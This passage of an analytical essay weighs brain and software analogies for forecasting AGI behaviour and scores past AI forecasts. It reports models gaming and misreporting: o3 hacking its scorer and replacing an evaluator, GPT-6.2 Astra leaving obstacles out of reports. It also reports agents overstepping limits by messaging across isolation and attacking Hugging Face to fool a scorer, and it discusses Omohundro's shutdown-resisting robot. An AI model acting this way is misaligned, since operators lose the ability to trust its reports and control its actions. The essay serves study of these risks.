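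Testers could try a small version of this now by training the complaints agent never to close a file without reading it, then putting the agent under time pressure and letting it write a helper program. If the helper closes unread files, the agent's rule applied only to its own actions.

Amodei still thinks trained dispositions could be dangerous. He worries that a model could pick up an inclination to rebel from science fiction, or become convinced that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat everyone else, or that some of its personas might simply enjoy power. But Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's LLMs, whereas Byrnes fears a different kind of machine. Amodei could be right about the next few years and Byrnes about what follows.

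### What would count against each forecast

| Writer | Part of the brain relied on | Behaviour predicted | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | Soft constraints, in motives as well as thinking | Drops a plan when its makers object | A highly capable system understands the objection and carries on |
| Byrnes | Innate rewards, a learned value function and planning | Ruthless, unless someone builds in social drives | A system that learned only by reinforcement, from random weights, stays honest when it could cheat unseen |
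| Hawkins | The neocortex, without the older brain's urges | Has no ambitions beyond the goals people give it | A system with a harmless goal gathers power in order to achieve it |
| LeCun | A world model, with drives that engineers choose | Stays within built-in safeguards | Capable systems keep finding ways around safeguards that engineers tested carefully |
| Pope and Turner | Learning from simple rewards within a lifetime | Comes to value the things that led to reward | Systems with varied, sensible training abandon those things once they can get reward directly |
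| Yudkowsky and Soares | The evolution that produced the brain | Pursues goals its developers didn't intend or foresee | Developers predict a system's goals in advance, and the goals hold in new conditions as its abilities grow |
| Amodei | No particular part; human motives absorbed from text | Acts from a mixture of humanlike personas, some of them dangerous | The personas fade as reinforcement learning increases, and planning for results takes over |

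## Testing the rival assumption that AGI will act like conventional software

The forecaster who expects the complaints agent to close the files a second time is also using an analogy, between AGI and ordinary programs. She too has to show what connects the shared features to the predicted behaviour, and why that connection should hold for AGI.

### Seven numbers and four checks

In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after lift-off. An inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to code that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. The code converted a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can hold nothing larger than

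2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, so the number went over the limit and the guidance computer shut down, although the rocket didn't need the calculation after lift-off. The backup computer ran the same code and had already failed in the same way. The programmers had known of seven numbers that might cause such an error. They wrote checks for four and left out the rest, including this one, because they thought it could never get that large.

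Everyone who worked on Ariane 5 wanted it to fly, but nothing in the code represented that goal. A human navigator would have ignored an absurd reading from an instrument she no longer needed. The software analogy is strongest when it generalises from cases like this. A program executes its code, whatever its programmers meant, and catches mistakes only where somebody wrote a check. The argument is that AGI will be a program too, and that greater ability will just make it do the wrong thing more efficiently.

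The connection is sound for conventional software, because the guidance program had no knowledge of rockets to check its instructions against. But fixed rules can produce flexible results, so the forecaster has to show more than that AGI will be a program. They have to show that it will either lack the knowledge to tell what its makers meant or have that knowledge and not act on it.

### A chess robot that resists the off switch

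Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is an influential argument for the second possibility. Omohundro argues that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program it to do these things, because staying on and gaining computing power help it win more games. Omohundro also expects such a system to improve itself and to protect its goals from change.

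Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Designers would then have to write in each safeguard, like the checks on Ariane's seven numbers, and any they forgot would be missing. But he derives these drives from the economic theory of rational agents, which would apply equally to an animal that maximised expected utility. Like the software analogy, his argument assumes that the system has a definite utility function and never departs from it.

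In an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to a common way of defending such predictions. People argue that most possible designs for an advanced AI would seek power, so the one we build probably will. Garfinkel compared this to predicting that aeroplanes will have open windows. With ten windows, each open or shut, there are

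2¹⁰ = 1,024

combinations, and 1,023 of them leave at least one window open. Engineers nevertheless choose the remaining one. Garfinkel recommends asking whether the process that produces a technology favours benign designs.

Training a neural network only to win at chess doesn't favour agents that leave the off switch alone, and a penalty for disabling the switch applies only to the attempts that trainers notice. Omohundro's drives are therefore a reasonable warning about what happens when nobody counteracts them, but they can't show how well developers will counteract them.

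### What the genie takes literally

In a 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm imagine the literal machine as a Golem Genie, an unstoppably powerful being that asks for a set of moral principles and will enforce them with great precision throughout the universe. In some Jewish folk tales, a golem does exactly as it is told, and they mention one that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. They test several moral theories on the genie and expect bad results from each. For example, a genie told to satisfy everyone's desires might change those desires to make them easier to satisfy.

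They call one of the genie's two main properties "literalness", meaning that it recognises only precise specifications and violates common sense as a result. This could describe a machine that doesn't understand loosely worded requests, or one that understands them but acts on the precise specification anyway, like Bensinger's genie. For example, the golem that keeps polishing the dish might believe that its owner wants paper-thin crockery, or it might know that he doesn't.

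The operators of the complaints agent could tell these cases apart by asking it, before it starts, what would count as a good result for the people who wrote in. An agent that takes words literally might answer "an empty list", a mistake that better language skills would fix. Those skills would not fix an agent that strictly pursues an empty list, which could answer "a helpful reply to each customer" and then close all 4,000 files.

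### The boat that didn't finish the race

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described what has become the standard example of specification gaming. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and those points were the agent's reward.

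The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

The agent was a neural network, and no one had programmed it to circle the lagoon, but its behaviour fits the software analogy well. It had learned from a score and the picture on the screen. It had no information about races that could have marked the circling as a mistake so, like Ariane's guidance program, it had nothing to check its objective against.

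### Ten answers of "no"

Large language models do have that knowledge. If they stopped exploiting loopholes once they understood what people wanted, lack of understanding would explain most specification gaming, and the problem would shrink as models improved. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, found evidence against this.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on programming and AI research tasks. "Reward hacking" is another name for specification gaming. In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation as fast as possible. The scoring system had already computed the correct answer for comparison, so o3 wrote code that found and returned this answer. The code also interfered with the timing, which made the program look almost infinitely fast. In another task,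 o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score.

METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan in the first example adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably said its actions were what the user wanted, so o3 didn't always recognise its own cheating. The "no" answers show that o3 could judge the plan correctly when asked, but not that it had made this judgment before choosing the plan.

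METR also ran one task with added instructions, such as not to cheat or to solve the problem in the intended way, testing each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to exploit the scorer in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to exploit the scorer in 14 of 20 runs. METR notes that the story was somewhat contrived and the model may not have believed it.

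METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in over 30% of runs on a set of AI research problems. On one of those problems, it eventually cheated in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function on the research problems, which may have brought loopholes to mind and made them easier to find. People who tried the same tasks were offered money for high scores, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. A few cheated more simply, for example by starting the clock late.

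A smaller test, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, put five models through four scenarios, one adapted from METR's AI research problems and two from the work of Palisade, another group that tests AI systems. The test also found that o3 exploited loopholes most, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 did so less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results are rough because another language model judged them using a single prompt. But all five models are software, so that fact can't explain the differences between them.

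METR attributes the cheating to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever gets a high score, and says its tests probably resemble the tasks on which developers train their models. METR gave o3 no reward for its scores, so the cheating looks like a habit carried over from training. If so, an instruction not to cheat was one of several influences on o3's behavior, and the others usually outweighed it. Soft constraints can produce this result as easily as a rigid rule can.

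### Barnett's challenge

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already undermined one of the older warnings about AI. As he read them, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had expected it to be very hard to specify a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would. By 2023, developers could get something close to such a function by describing an outcome to GPT-4 and asking how good it was. Barnett concluded that part of the problem had turned out to be easier than the three had predicted, and that they should change their minds accordingly. He didn't claim that this made AI safe, or that they had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

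Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that the hard part had always been making a superintelligence want what people value, not making it understand those values. They expected it to learn them anyway, because knowing what people value helps to predict them. In their view, a model that can describe a good outcome on request may not be trying to bring one about.

The reply is historically right about the central argument, which Bensinger had made in 2013. But Barnett has a point about how people presented it. The Golem Genie recognises only precise specifications, so a reader who met the warnings in that form could fairly conclude that machines would be bad at common sense. The reply's claim about machines has gained support since 2023. The model that answered "no" ten times could tell what its users wanted and had done something else.

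In 2020, Garfinkel raised a harder question for the older warnings. Engineers have trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, though nobody can write precise rules for either, so he asked why human preferences should be different. The helicopter is the more relevant example because the system has learned to fly well, not just to recognise good flying. Training can evidently produce behaviour that nobody could specify. But trainers may never notice failures that are less obvious than a helicopter crash, such as a polite but false reply to a customer.

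Barnett's function might also help with what an AI wants. Developers could use a model's ratings as the objective in training, and constitutional AI already works partly this way. The trouble is that a strong search finds the rater's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rates 99% of possible plans correctly but gives top marks to the other 1%, which are disastrous. An agent that considers one plan has a 1% chance of meeting a disastrous one. For an agent that considers 500 independent plans and picks the one with the highest rating, the chance that at least one disaster is among the candidates is

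1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

If a rater mistakenly gives a disastrous plan higher marks than any good plan, an agent searching for the highest-rated plan will almost certainly choose the disastrous one. A rater with an ordinary person's judgment could therefore be reliable enough to check an agent's everyday work, but not to serve as the target of a superintelligent search.

### Agents that studied their examiner

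In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and use security weaknesses. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and hand in a secret code as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. Some agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and together worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into anything. After reading a paper about the test, they also came to believe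 that the scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained a code in the wrong way.

About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked so they could fool it, more than stealing answers. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Under this classification, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, and they didn't study how the behaviour had arisen in training.

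The agents were wrong about the scorer. It didn't read their records, so they could have got full marks by handing in the codes they already had.

Conventional software given an impossible task would have stopped with an error or repeated the same attempt. These agents invented new methods, tested theories, dropped some that failed and divided the work among themselves. They were willing to change almost anything except their goal of passing the test. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents very rarely even considered telling a human.

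Some of the agents' behaviour also doesn't fit the description suggested so far, of a system that understands its instructions and strictly pursues a score. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do. One researcher suggested that earlier training to collaborate in certain settings might explain this.

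Another agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but first asked the others for their consent. One objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had itself found a way into Hugging Face's servers. The first agent's decision fits Loosemore's prediction that an AGI would drop a plan when someone objected, but the objection concerned only a single email, and the attack on Hugging Face continued.

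### Persistence without permission

Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that had acted without permission in tests and misreported its work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports one improvement, which was that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

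Persistence and overstepping are easy to confuse in training. Suppose the complaints agent needs a customer's address and the records system blocks access to it. The agent's operators will be pleased if it finds the address in an earlier letter, but not if it uses a manager's password. Both methods overcome the obstacle, and they earn the same reward if the agent is rewarded for finished replies. The one-rule complaints tool doesn't have this problem, because it stops when access is blocked.

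The next release had a related fault. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Conventional software can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, but the company's engineers had written code for that. Nobody is known to have written such code for Astra. A forecaster who expected software to detect tests or hide problems only where a programmer had made it do so would not have predicted these results.

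### Wrong in the same way, or wrong at random

All these cases come from people who were looking for misbehaviour or had just suffered from it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines models' mistakes more generally. An AI that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while an incoherent one should go wrong differently each time, with mistakes that serve no goal.

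To separate the two, they gave a model the same task many times and used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from inconsistency, which Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence, is

error-incoherence = variance / error

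Suppose a customer is owed a refund of £100, and three agents each handle the same complaint many times. The second and third agents each have two amounts that they pay equally often.

| Refund paid | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always £80 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| £80 or £120 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| £70 or £110 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 80% |

The first agent may be following a policy of underpaying. The second agent's errors are just as large each time, but no policy explains them.

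Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each task at least 30 times, and they used a probability-based version of the formula for multiple-choice questions. The inconsistent share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions.

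Long reasoning might only mean that a question is hard, so they also compared each model's attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual for that question from those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent. Deliberately letting a model reason for longer, however, improved accuracy and, for most models, made the errors slightly more consistent, perhaps because the model had more chances to correct itself.

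As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions their errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. A model can become more incoherent by this measure without becoming more erratic, because error-incoherence is only the share of squared error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 1,600 and a variance of 400, and a large one has a bias² of 100 and a variance of 300. Error-incoherence rises from 20% to 75%, yet the large model makes much smaller errors and its answers scatter less.

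In an experiment that bears directly on the software analogy, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of several sizes to imitate a conventional program they had written. The program is a rigid optimiser that moves step by step towards an explicit objective, the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The networks learned to head for the right place but had trouble staying on course over many steps, so they didn't become rigid optimisers. Larger networks did better overall, and they reduced their bias much faster than their variance.

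### Rigid, flexible or neither

Conventional software gives the same output for the same input unless a programmer adds randomness. The software that runs an LLM usually picks each word partly by chance, so the network could give different answers to the same prompt and still be a program. But such variation does count against the forecast of algorithmic rigidity. An agent that closed all 4,000 files in one run, answered them properly in the next and forwarded them to the legal department in a third would be hard to describe as carrying out a fixed rule literally.

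People are also inconsistent. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues reported in 2016 that when software developers estimated the completion time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. In this respect, LLMs resemble people more than they resemble conventional programs. This resemblance offers little support for the forecast that AGI will be flexible, because the models changed their answers when nothing relevant had changed.

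Inconsistency also makes copies of an agent more useful as reviewers. Fifty copies with the same weights share their biases, so they add little as independent judges of what "clear" means. Their random errors are largely independent, however, so averaging n answers divides the variance by n. Averaging the answers of four copies of the third agent in the table would reduce the variance from 400 to 100 and leave the bias² at 100. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging reduced variance in this way, but they point out that it rarely works for actions in the world, because an action such as deleting a customer's file can't be repeated and averaged.

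They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently, partly because almost none of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to steadily maximising a fixed quantity. Garfinkel's example of the aeroplane windows also counts against this argument. Developers train systems to finish long tasks rather than picking them at random, and a system that wanders off course fails at those tasks.

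The study also used tasks where the scoring matched what people wanted, such as questions with a known right answer. Hägele and colleagues worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors would dominate as models improve. METR's results on o3 fit that concern, since the model exploited the scorer in every run of one research problem. The complaints agent's likely failures therefore depend on its training. If its trainers rewarded it for closing files, it will probably keep closing them unread. If they rewarded it for getting customers their answers, the operators should worry more about a long job in which the agent answers 3,000 complaints well and then, for no reason anyone can find, sends the remaining replies to the wrong addresses.

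## Scoring past forecasts and deciding how much weight the analogy gets

People have used brain analogies to forecast AI for decades, and some of those forecasts are old enough to check. A forecaster can be right about what machines will be able to do, or when, and still be wrong about how they will behave, so each claim needs its own score.

### What makes a forecast checkable

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh set out ways to judge AI predictions. They sort predictions by type, because a date has to be checked differently from a philosophical argument. They also look at the method behind each prediction, the assumptions it needs, and whether any observation would prove it wrong. In the cases they studied, experts were generally overconfident, and explicit models did better than expert judgement. Predictions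 of when AI would arrive did poorly. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier collected 95 of these, and the most common prediction, from experts and non-experts alike, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

One of the forecasters Armstrong and his colleagues assessed was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who used human thinking to predict where machines would fail. In 1965 he argued that people tolerate ambiguity and pick out what matters without checking every possibility, and that the programs of the day could do neither. Armstrong and his colleagues rated him highly because he named particular weaknesses that AI research then ran into. His success doesn't extend to LLMs, which handle ambiguous sentences fairly well.

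A result that the forecaster's opponents also expected can't favour either side.

### Yudkowsky's posts of 2008

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued in several blog posts against the idea that neural networks should become intelligent because brains are networks too. He compared people who believed this to an alchemist who adds lemon glazing to a recipe for gold because both are yellow. A circuit board can add, and its beads of solder look a little like the beads of an abacus, but it would add just as well if every abacus on Earth vanished. He thought engineers should expect a design to work only when they can explain how it will work.

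He gave no date and named no result that would prove him wrong. In 2023, after LLMs had become impressive, LessWrong readers disagreed about what he had claimed.

Yudkowsky's defenders said he was attacking a bad inference. Someone can believe that neural networks will lead to AGI and still think most people who believe it do so for a poor reason. He had also complained that nobody could see how networks reached their answers, which is an objection about safety and doesn't imply that networks will fail. On this reading, he was right if likeness to a brain is weak evidence of intelligence, and nothing since 2008 has shown otherwise. A network with brain-like units can still be useless if it has too little data or the wrong training.

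Critics thought he had predicted that neural networks would fail. He had written that they had gone 30 years without producing real AI, though he added that this alone proved nothing, and he told a commenter that he was "no fan of neurons". He had also said that if he didn't know his AI design would work, it wouldn't. That last claim has done badly as a forecast about engineering, because companies trained LLMs without a full theory of intelligence and found out what the models could do by trying them.

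One defender suggested that Yudkowsky might have kept any optimism about neural networks to himself to avoid speeding up a dangerous technology. That is possible, but we can't score a forecast he never published. His logical point is sound, but the posts were bad advice for readers who used them to judge which methods would succeed.

The dispute also covered aeroplanes. Yudkowsky had written that the Wright brothers relied on calculations, not their plane's likeness to a bird, to predict that it would fly. A critic replied that the brothers had copied their method of steering, twisting the wings, directly from birds. Another reader pointed out that they tested designs in a wind tunnel before building them. The brothers took an idea from birds and had reason to trust it because of their tests. Brain analogies can likewise suggest mechanisms for AI researchers to look for, but they aren't much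 evidence that a given system has them.

### Cannell's bet on likeness

Jacob Cannell took the opposite side in a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He argued that the cortex is mostly a general-purpose learner that acquires its skills from experience, and that evolution did not fill the brain with hundreds of specialised programs. He also argued that deep learning (training networks with many layers) works on much the same principles as the cortex. If so, engineers could get to AGI by enlarging networks and training them for a long time.

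This forecast did well on abilities. Larger networks with more training gained far more general skills than almost anyone expected in 2015, and Cannell later claimed credit for predicting this. He also said that people who expected humanlike AI had been right that it would need a long education and share many human limitations.

The forecast that LLMs would share human limitations has a mixed record. Some LLMs fall back on practised solutions as people do, and mistake unfamiliar games for Tetris. But Centaur could repeat 256 digits, far more than most people can, and Claude adds by a method that schools don't teach. Cannell also claimed that LLMs and brains arrive at the same internal representations, but the evidence for this comes partly from the disputed brain scores. He reasoned that LLMs should think like people because both learn from similar data with similar aims. A commenter made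 the more basic objection that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would also fit that description, and nobody would expect it to think like a person.

Cannell wrote that LLMs aren't alien but that this doesn't make them safe, since people share a brain design and still don't reliably share one another's goals. He was more hopeful about the training data, because a model that learns from human writing can pick up human values to some degree, and developers can choose the writing. The success of larger networks doesn't test this claim, which is separate from the one he made in 2015.

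### Loosemore's two predictions

Loosemore predicted in 2014 that designs of the Canonical Logical AI type would never reach AGI. Building one that did would refute him, and nobody had done so by December 2026. He gets some credit, but his prediction has no deadline, and his opponents expected the same result. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that traditional logical AI wouldn't produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. We therefore can't use the failure of logical designs to judge whether Loosemore or Yudkowsky understood AGI better.

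Loosemore also predicted that a system governed by many soft constraints would be inherently stable, so no single faulty goal could take over its behavior. He didn't say how to measure stability, but a fair measure would be how often such systems keep doing something after they can detect that their makers don't want it.

If today's LLMs count as constraint-based systems, they are evidence against Loosemore's prediction about stability. OpenAI's o3 kept exploiting its scorer although it could say that users didn't want that, and hundreds of agents joined an attack that many of them knew was outside their task. Loosemore could reasonably answer that an LLM trained heavily on a narrow score isn't the design he meant. But then he can't count what LLMs can do as support for his design, and his prediction remains untested.

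### Dating AGI from the brain's computation

Forecasts of dates are easier to score than forecasts of stability. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to match that by 2010. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) notes that they did so in 2008, so the hardware forecast was very good. Human-level AI did not arrive then. One reader thought Yudkowsky had been unfair, because Moravec expected human-level AI only once that much computing power was cheap enough for ordinary research.

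A more elaborate attempt came in 2020. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes how Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Her answer ran to 169 pages. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and people usually treat the result as a date for AGI. The calculation goes roughly like this:

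1. Estimate how much computation a human brain uses.
2. Work out how much it would take to train a network on that scale. The answer depends on whether the system must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years.
3. Make other estimates from biology, such as the computation in all animals' nervous systems over the whole of evolution, and take a weighted average.
4. Estimate how fast the available computation will grow, counting more spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms.
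5. Find the year in which the amount available reaches the amount needed.

Better algorithms count as extra computation because they let developers get the same result with less computation. Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

A much simplified version fits on one line:

years = log₁₀(computation needed / computation available) / log₁₀(yearly growth)

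The largest training run in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, and the gap to AGI was about twelve powers of ten. Cotra's assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson's later update, imply that effective computation would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or about 0.4 powers of ten. At that rate, closing the gap would take 12 / 0.4 = 30 years, and AGI would arrive in 2050.

### The parameter that failed

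Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) goes back over the forecast with six more years of data. He draws on a 2025 check by John Crox, who compared the assumptions with measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Effective computation had grown about 10.7 times a year. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of chips. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year and which turned out to be about 200%. (Alexander's text at one point gives the expected yearly growth as 3.6 times, but that is Epoch's figure for computation without better algorithms.)

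The simplified formula shows how much each error mattered. The factor of 1.9 for computation in the top row is 2.5 divided by 1.3.

| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly gain from algorithms | Combined growth | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × | 1.3 × | 2.5 × | 2050 |
| 3.6 × | 1.3 × | 4.7 × | 2038 |
| 1.9 × | 3.0 × | 5.7 × | 2036 |
| 3.6 × | 3.0 × | 10.8 × | 2032 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone makes the forecast date 14 years earlier. The smaller errors also all made the date too late, and correcting them together moves it by nearly as much. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's fuller model, the resulting date was 2030.

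Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that doesn't exist yet. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. The study's rate, without her adjustment, would still have given a date of about 2044. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

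Her forecast hasn't failed in the strict sense. There is no agreed AGI, and she allowed a 10% chance that one would come by 2031. One standard way to score a probability is the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Cotra's 10% forecast scores 0.81 if transformative AI comes by 2031 and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. One event can't show whether her probabilities were sensible, but most of her inputs have already been tested, and in 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

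### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky had rejected the method before most of these data were available. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently.

In his account, the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He expected biology-based estimates to give dates that are too late, because knowledge tends to grow and researchers look for methods that need less computing power.

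He also tried the assumption about algorithms on the past. If they improve by 30% a year, the gain from 2006 to 2021 is

1.3¹⁵ = 51

so a team with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the computing power should have been able to match any result of 2021. He found that absurd.

Events have supported much of Yudkowsky's argument. The forecast's worst error concerned knowledge, the factor he said no one could graph, and it made the date too late. But he also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened, since most of the progress came from larger data centres and measurable gains in efficiency. The main exception is that from 2024 developers got better results by letting models work longer on each answer. Alexander considers this too small to count as the shift Yudkowsky had in mind, but some of Alexander's critics think it does count.

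According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and one from Epoch kept Cotra's way of estimating how much training computation AGI needs and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Cotra's method gives a plausible date with the right growth rates, but people found those rates in hindsight. In 2020, uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress should have widened the forecast's range of dates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, criticised Cotra's model for using single numbers instead of ranges for such figures.

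### What a correct date would show

Suppose AGI does arrive in 2032, as the corrected calculation has it. That would say surprisingly little about whether the brain was the right yardstick. If Cotra's brain-based requirement were wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by

3 / log₁₀(10.8) = 2.9 years

With growth this fast, a poor guess about the brain gives nearly the same answer as a good one. Alexander makes the related point that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out in the weighted average.

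The calculation would be even less useful for forecasting behaviour. A kind person and a swindler have brains that do about the same amount of computation on about 20 watts, so the calculation doesn't capture whatever makes one of them listen to objections.

Forecasts of ability have the same limit. Cannell was right that larger networks would acquire general skills, but an agent needs those skills both to answer complaints well and to forge the replies convincingly. Some forecasters also get the timing about right for partly mistaken reasons. One commenter on LessWrong recalled that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, based half on trends in computing power and half on discoveries in neuroscience. The commenter thinks the leading systems ended up making little use of those discoveries.

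The same caution applies to failed forecasts. Some of Yudkowsky's critics argue that because he underrated neural networks in 2008, readers should distrust his later claim that a trained network won't acquire human values. His earlier mistake is a reason to give his confidence less weight, but it doesn't refute his argument about values. That argument rests on separate premises, which need to be checked against how trained systems behave.

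A good record on past forecasts carries over to a new one when both depend on the same step in the reasoning. If someone had repeatedly used some feature of the brain to predict how new AI systems would respond to objections, and had usually been right, that would be a reason to trust the next such prediction. None of the forecasters here has such a record.

### From 50% to 53%, or to 75%

Probabilities can show how much weight a resemblance deserves. In a hypothetical group of 200 AI systems, 100 would accept correction from their operators when it mattered. A forecaster who picks one of the 200 at random should give it a 50% chance of accepting correction.

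She then learns that the system has some brain-like feature. Suppose 90 of the 100 systems that would accept correction have it, and so do 80 of the 100 that would not. That leaves 170 systems with the feature, and

90 / (90 + 80) = 53%

She has learned something true about the system, but her forecast has hardly changed, because the feature is nearly as common among the systems she is worried about as among the others.

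Now suppose that she gives the system a direct test. She lets it make various mistakes and has an operator object, sometimes wrongly. If 90 of the systems that would accept correction pass, and 30 of the others do, a pass raises her estimate to

90 / (90 + 30) = 75%

What matters in both cases is the ratio between the two groups, which is 1.125 for the feature and 3 for the test. For a failed test it is 10 to 70, or 1/7. Multiplying the starting odds by these ratios, as with the brain scores, gives the results for other starting estimates:

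| Starting estimate | Has the brain-like feature | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 43% | 3% |
| 50% | 53% | 75% | 13% |
| 80% | 82% | 92% | 36% |

Someone who starts out doubtful still has more doubt than confidence after a pass, so the starting estimate needs a defence too.

The test is less useful if more than 30% of the systems that would ignore their operators in real work can pass it. That share might be 80% if many of them can spot a test and behave well during it. A pass would then raise the estimate from 50% to only 53%, the same as the brain-like feature does. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Testers can lower the share that passes by making the test hard to tell from ordinary work.

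A brain-like feature could also be much stronger evidence than in this example. If Byrnes is right that innate social drives make people considerate, a working copy of those drives could be such a feature. Suppose 60% of the systems that would accept correction had a copy and only 10% of the others did. Finding one in a system would raise the estimated chance that it would accept correction from 50% to 86%. Likeness to a brain is strong evidence when the shared feature produces the behaviour and is rare in systems that behave otherwise. Being a neural network is almost no evidence, because the leading systems are all neural networks, whether or not they accept correction.

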